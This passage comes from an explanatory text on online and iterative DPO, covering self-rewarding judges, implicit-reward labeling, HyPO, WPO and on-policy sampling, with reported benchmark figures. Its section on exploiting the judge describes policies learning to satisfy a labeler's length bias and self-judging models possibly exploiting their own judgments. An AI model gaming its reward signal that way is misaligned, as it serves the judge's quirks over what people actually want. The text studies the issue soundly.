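Xu and colleagues therefore dropped the judge and used opposed prompts, much as in RLCD. They asked the policy for a response worth 10 out of 10 and another worth 3, and labeled the first as chosen. They raised the lower target to 5 in the second round and 9 in the third to make the two responses harder to tell apart. Mistral models trained this way scored up to 34.5% on AlpacaEval 2 after correction for length. The models had already been trained on existing preference data, so the method supplemented those labels rather than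 replacing them.

A stronger model can also guide a self-judging policy without scoring every response. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment research experiments and also served as the reward model, while Claude Opus 4.5 gave written feedback to improve Haiku's judgments. The team treated training directly on Opus's scores as an upper limit on performance, but considered it too impractical for ordinary use. The method trains on rewards instead of DPO pairs, but developers using DPO face the same problem when the best judge is much larger than the policy.

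### The implicit reward as labeler

After a first round of DPO, a developer can rank new responses by the trained policy's implicit reward, which requires no judging prompt or extra training. The highest- and lowest-ranked responses become the next pair.

Lin and colleagues compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. They trained both on UltraFeedback, starting from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and used each to label new pairs for two more rounds of DPO. The first round had raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 5.9% to 10.1%. The next two raised it to 13.9% with the separate reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

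The two kinds of reward model were about equally accurate on responses like those in their training data. On other datasets, the separate reward model was more accurate in over 90% of the comparisons. Iterative DPO needs a reward model that stays accurate on unfamiliar data, because the prompts may be new and the policy's responses change from round to round.

The weakness that Razin and colleagues identified, sensitivity to wording, follows from how each model's rewards change during training. A separate reward model takes the dot product of a learned list of numbers and the response's hidden representation. If only that list changes during training, a step on one pair changes the reward of another response in proportion to

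h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected),

where h is a hidden representation. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the chosen response also gains.

With the implicit reward, training on a chosen answer can lower the reward for a paraphrase of it. Suppose the chosen answer is "Yes" and a paraphrase is "Absolutely". Both could start the same reply, so raising the probability of "Yes" can reduce the probability of "Absolutely", which lowers its implicit reward.

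To test this, the researchers trained models to prefer four sentences expressing agreement to four expressing disagreement. Both types of reward model ranked these sentences perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the sentences, the separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked only about 2% correctly. The implicit models had learned to prefer particular words, and their preferences were reversed for other words with the same meaning.

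The team also proves a simplified version for one-word responses and fixed hidden representations. In this case, the difference between the implicit rewards of two unseen words never changes during training, so the model can't learn to rank them.

Real preference data contains far more varied wording than eight sentences, and the gap in ordinary tests was much smaller. But new responses from the same policy are often rewordings of familiar answers, and the implicit reward is weakest on those.

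### Fresh responses without labels

The KL penalty needs fresh responses but no labels. *The Importance of Online Data* uses this in an algorithm called Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs. The policy also writes new responses, and the algorithm lowers each one's log-probability in proportion to

λ · log (π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

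where the constant λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. If the log-ratio is negative, the same rule raises the response's probability.

The penalty on fresh responses addresses the failure in which DPO moves probability to a response outside the data. Suppose the reference model gives response C a probability of 0.1%, but DPO has raised it to 90%. C's log-ratio is now 6.8, and about nine out of ten fresh responses are C, so the penalty sharply lowers C's probability.

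On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had a win rate of 50.5% with HyPO and 44.4% with DPO, and its KL divergence was 49 with HyPO and 69 with DPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on UltraFeedback, DPO lowered its MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO also scored higher on AlpacaEval 2 (30.7% against DPO's 28.4%).

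HyPO still had a lower win rate on summaries than published PPO results. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting, but it doesn't distinguish good new responses from bad ones. If a good response and a bad one have both become much more likely and have the same log-ratio, the penalty pushes their probabilities down equally.

### Old pairs with new weights

*WPO* (2024), short for weighted preference optimization, reuses stored pairs without collecting new responses or labels. It weights each pair based on how likely the current policy is to generate its two responses, so likelier pairs influence training more, as they would if the policy had generated the data.

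The probability of a whole response is too small to use directly, so the method normalizes it by length, which gives roughly an average probability per token. It then multiplies the two responses' averages to get the pair's weight, because the chance of the policy writing both responses is the product of their probabilities. Averages of 0.6 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.30, while averages of 0.3 and 0.2 give 0.06, so the second pair counts a fifth as much.

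*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this method doesn't properly imitate fresh sampling. Suppose the model that generated the data produced response A ten times as often as response B, but the current policy produces them equally often. The method gives A and B the same weight, but A still has ten times the influence because it appears ten times as often in the data. The correct weight is the response's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the model that generated the data. Using the current probability alone is correct only if that model produced every response equally often.

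The same paper reports that the method still consistently improved on DPO in its experiments. Reweighting may help mainly by reducing the influence of responses the policy would never write. However, it can't supply comparisons the dataset lacks, such as ones that expose mistakes the policy has only recently started to make.

### When fresh responses help

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling from the current policy helps more when the starting model rarely writes the best responses. The policy then has to change a lot during training, which makes the old pairs less relevant. New samples add little if the starting model already writes the best responses often.

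They tested this on language models with artificial rewards based on length. In one task, the best response was the shortest possible, which the starting model almost never wrote. In another, it was one close to the average length in the dataset. They trained a reward model on stored pairs and used it to score the fresh responses, so sampling added no new preference labels.

The team kept the number of responses per update at 64 but varied how many the policy generated at once, from 64 to 256. With 256, the policy took four steps before generating again, so the later steps used responses from a slightly older version of the policy. In the shortest-response task, PPO shortened the responses faster with smaller, fresher batches. In the average-length task, batch size made almost no difference.

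A third task also rewarded short responses, but the team shortened 95% of the responses in the preference data so that they no longer resembled the starting model's. Fresh sampling again had a clear advantage. In both tasks that rewarded short responses, DPO with fresh pairs did better than offline DPO and PPO. In the task that rewarded average length, all the methods did about equally well.

These results help explain why the benefit of online training varies so much. Lanchantin and colleagues found that responses a few steps old do little harm, and ten steps hardly mattered in their experiments, but four were enough to slow learning in one task. Responses presumably become stale faster when each step moves the policy further, so a developer can't choose an interval from the number of steps alone.

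Tajwar and colleagues also tested using each fresh response for more than one update. For a method that trains on the best of several samples, two updates per response worked better than one, but many more made the results worse. Eight updates did not harm PPO, probably because it stops rewarding changes once a response's probability has moved too far. DPO has no such mechanism, so heavy reuse may be riskier with it.

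### Exploiting the judge and losing variety

Fresh sampling also helps a policy find responses that the labeler overrates. Tajwar and colleagues note that real preference labels often favor responses much longer than the starting model's. By their account, fresh sampling is most effective when the highest-reward responses are far from the starting model's, as these longer ones are. Some of fresh sampling's measured advantage may come from learning to satisfy the judge's biases faster.

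Responses grew longer in both of the main experiments with new labels. Guo and colleagues grouped responses of similar length to check whether length explained their result, and people still rated online DPO's responses higher. Yuan and colleagues left open whether their model was exploiting its own judgments. Self-judging is difficult because training changes the judge along with the policy, and no step in the loop realigns the judge with human opinion.

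Replacing the reference model after each round can turn a small bias in the judge into a large one in the trained model. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely, but the judge gives the longer one 0.1 more reward. With a beta of 0.1, the longer answer's share rises from 50% to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three, even though the judge's bias stays the same.

The loss can reduce the variety of responses even when the judge is unbiased. Tajwar and colleagues show that when a DPO-like update lowers the probability of a rejected response, much of that probability moves to the responses that are already most likely. They see this as an advantage because the policy quickly concentrates on a few high-reward responses, but it may be a drawback for creative writing or questions with several good answers. It can also make new pairs less useful for training, since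 a policy that writes nearly the same answer four times gives the labeler little to compare.

Keeping the original reference model limits this drift but makes the improvement smaller. Working in rounds also lets developers have people check some of the new pairs before the policy trains on them.

### What remains of DPO's simplicity?

The methods bring back different parts of the work that DPO was meant to avoid.

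| Method | New responses | New labels | Models besides the policy and reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | None | None | None |
| WPO | None | None | None |
| HyPO | At every step | None | None |
| Implicit reward as labeler | In rounds | Computed from probabilities | Earlier DPO model and its reference model |
| Self-rewarding | In rounds, four per prompt | 12 scorings per prompt | None for judging |
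| Online AI feedback | At every step, two per prompt | Two comparisons per prompt | Judge |
| PPO | Throughout training | One score per response | Reward model and value function |

Even with a judge at every step, online DPO needs no value function or estimate of how much each token contributed to the result. The labeler only has to pick the better response, so a developer can replace a reward model with a judge, a program or a person without changing the loss.

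Online DPO is simplest to run in rounds, because generation, labeling and training can then happen one after another, each with its own software, and the models don't all have to be in memory at once. If the system makes new pairs at every step, it has to coordinate the policy, the text generator and the labeler throughout training. It then differs from PPO mainly in how it updates the policy.
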